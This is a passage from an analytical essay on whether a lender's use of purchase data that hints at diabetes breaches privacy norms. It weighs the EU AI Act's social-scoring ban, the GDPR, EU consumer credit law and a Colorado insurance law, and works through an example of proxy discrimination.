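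Another reply is that preferences are evidence about norms, even if they are not norms. Tamber and colleagues go further, arguing that human judgement partly defines what counts as a privacy violation. This is plausible for manners between friends, where a practice that nobody minds is unlikely to breach a norm. It is less plausible for lending, where most respondents may be healthy and so have little to lose from a rule that harms people with diabetes.

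It seems possible to test whether a model follows a norm without first proving that the norm is just. Use privacy takes this approach by leaving the judgement to a separate "oracle". But whoever supplies the norm then has to defend it. The labels in CIMemories, for example, are based on unanimous judgements by GPT-5. This unanimity shows that the model was consistent, but it gives a company that fails the test little reason to accept the result.

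### The EU's ban on some scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act contains a similar norm. It bans AI systems that score people if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in social contexts "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected". It also bans scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, wherever the data came from. The ban applies to companies as well as public authorities.

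The European Commission approved guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* analyzes them in detail. To apply the ban on treatment in unrelated contexts to the lender, an auditor would have to establish the following.

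**The system evaluates people over a period of time.** A single rating based on one isolated context is not enough. The Commission's example is a surveillance system in refugee camps that uses cameras and motion sensors to assess over time whether particular migrants might abscond. An auditor would check the dates of the records behind each score, and a year of loyalty-card purchases would probably qualify.

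**The score is based on behaviour or personal characteristics.** Both terms are broad under the guidelines, and personal characteristics include those that a system has only inferred or predicted. The auditor would have to show that the purchases affect the score, using a paired test or a measure of influence. She might not have to show that B stands for diabetes, since buying things is arguably social behaviour. The ban could therefore apply even if nobody has worked out what the purchases reveal, a case that use privacy can't handle.

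**The score leads to the treatment.** Under the guidelines, the treatment must result at least partly from the score. A person may make the final decision, and another company may have produced the score, as long as the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role. An auditor could measure that role by giving loan officers copies of the same files with different scores. The score would clearly matter if they approved 60% of the files with a high score and 20% of the same files with a low one, but hardly matter if the figures were 60% and 58%. The guidelines set no threshold for how large the effect must be.

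The auditor should also test the whole chain from purchases to decision, because purchases can affect the score, and the score can affect some decisions, without purchases affecting any decision. This would happen if purchases moved scores only between 700 and 710 while loan officers reacted only to scores below 500. The ban also covers systems that can cause such treatment but have not yet, so she could run these tests before launch.

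**The treatment is unfavourable or detrimental.** Treatment is unfavourable if someone fares worse than others, even without any particular harm, as when an authority singles people out for inspection. Detrimental treatment involves harm. To check this for the lender, an auditor could compare approvals with and without the condition on B, as in the calculation that gave 48 points.

**The context is unrelated.** The auditor would first have to trace where each piece of data came from, which requires the lender's records and perhaps its suppliers', because a model's weights don't show the origin of its data. Somebody then has to judge whether that context is related to lending. The guidelines ask whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation, and give examples of data that do not:

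- A tax authority uses people's social habits or internet connections to choose which tax returns to inspect.
- A labour agency uses marital status and data on chronic diseases to decide who gets help with finding work.
- A life insurer uses spending data from a bank to set its prices.
- A credit agency uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan.

The guidelines do permit credit scoring based on income, expenses and other relevant financial circumstances if it complies with consumer law. They also let a car insurer charge drivers more, in proportion to the risk, if their tracking devices record speeding.

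The other four conditions can largely be checked through measurement or record-keeping, but deciding whether two contexts are related requires a judgement about norms. The guidelines ease the auditor's task by requiring the provider and the organisation using the system to demonstrate, when a market surveillance authority checks it, that they use only data related to the context.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the provisions for enforcing it since 2 August 2025. FPF, writing no later than June 2026, reported that no authority had announced any action under the ban. The ban's meaning therefore still depends heavily on the Commission's examples.

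### Data protection and insurance law

The GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation* is broader and does not require a score or unfavourable treatment. Organisations must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The factors for judging compatibility include the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data and the consequences for the person.

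A lender can break this rule by processing pharmacy data even if the data never change a decision. An auditor would look for records of collection and processing, and would need to measure the data's influence mainly to assess the consequences. Authorities have already applied the GDPR to a system of this general kind. According to FPF, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had unlawfully processed personal data from several sources in a system for recording signs of fraud. The processing had no legal basis, and its purpose was not defined precisely enough.

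EU law on consumer credit is more specific. FPF notes that the Consumer Credit Directive prohibits lenders from using special categories of personal data, including health data, when they assess whether someone can repay, and from obtaining data from social networks. Purchases can count as health data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even if no prescription is needed. It is less clear whether the same applies to sugar-free sweets and foot cream.

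Another ruling, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), helps the applicant find out what happened. A phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people have a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, including the procedures and principles used to generate a score. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be. The rejected applicant could therefore learn that she would have got the loan without B, though not necessarily that B stands for diabetes.

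A 2021 Colorado law on insurance protects certain groups instead of certain contexts, so it could permit an insurer to use data from anywhere if no protected group suffered. The law restricts insurers' use of external consumer data, such as purchasing habits and credit scores, and of models built on such data. Discrimination is unfair under this law if the data correlate with a protected trait, such as race, sex or disability, the result is disproportionately negative for people with that trait, and this negative result exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with the insurance practice, for example with losses. In 2023, Colorado's regulator introduced rules on how life insurers must govern their use of such data, and it extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025.

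### A feature that is both a proxy and relevant

The hardest case for all these approaches is a feature that stands in for protected information and is also relevant to the decision for other reasons. Suppose that B marks a mixture of purchases. Some reveal diabetes, while others reflect insecure shift work, which makes missed payments more likely whether or not someone is ill. Among past borrowers with the same mix of diabetes and B as the 1,000 applicants, the following shares missed payments:

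| Past borrowers | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | 25% | 15% |
| Without diabetes | 15% | 5% |
| All | 23% | 5.5% |

A lender that doesn't know who has diabetes sees only the last row, where B is associated with a difference of 17.5 points. The first two rows show that B makes a difference of only 10 points among people with the same diabetes status. The other 7.5 points arise because diabetes is more common among people with B (80%) than among people without it (5%), and borrowers with diabetes miss payments more often.

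Prince and Schwarcz would count the use of B as proxy discrimination, because B is useful partly through its link with diabetes. Colorado's test would be harder to apply, even if it covered lenders and diabetes counted as a disability. A company could argue that B's "reasonable correlation" with losses is the full 17.5 points, and a critic that it is only the 10 points that remain when diabetes is held constant.

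A survey might not settle the matter either. Researchers could truthfully describe B as "purchases that predict missed payments" or as "purchases that suggest diabetes", and people might well accept the first and reject the second. An auditor could test this by giving each description to half of the respondents. If the answers differed greatly, she would learn that people have no firm view of B.

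The lender's best argument is that B is relevant because it predicts repayment. But training gives weight only to features that help predict the outcome, at least in past data. If predictive value were enough to make a feature relevant, almost every feature in a well-trained model would be relevant, and a ban on using data from unrelated contexts would have almost no effect. The Commission's labour agency example also counts against this argument. A chronic disease may well help predict whether someone will find work, yet the guidelines treat it as unrelated to a decision about help with finding a job.

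Contextual integrity gives a further reason to separate relevance from prediction. If people learn that buying glucose test strips can lead a lender to refuse them a loan, some may stop buying the strips or pay for them in cash. Neither helps them manage their illness, which is the pharmacy's purpose. A record of missed loan payments may also reveal illness, since people in hospital sometimes miss payments, but it comes from lending itself, and borrowers expect lenders to consider it.

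If people decide that the lender may use B for what it reveals about work but not for what it reveals about health, the lender could try to separate the two. It would train a model on past borrowers, using both B and diabetes as inputs, so that B counted for only its own 10 points. When scoring new applicants, it would treat everyone as having the average chance of diabetes. The lender would need past borrowers' diagnoses, which it might have no right to collect, although an independent body could perhaps hold them.

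The adjustment would remove only part of the disadvantage. B is present for 80% of applicants with diabetes and 5% of the others, so the average predicted risk would still be 7.5 points higher for people with diabetes, down from about 13 points without the adjustment. A norm against profiting from knowledge of someone's illness might permit the remaining gap, while a norm that illness should not prevent people from getting loans might forbid it.
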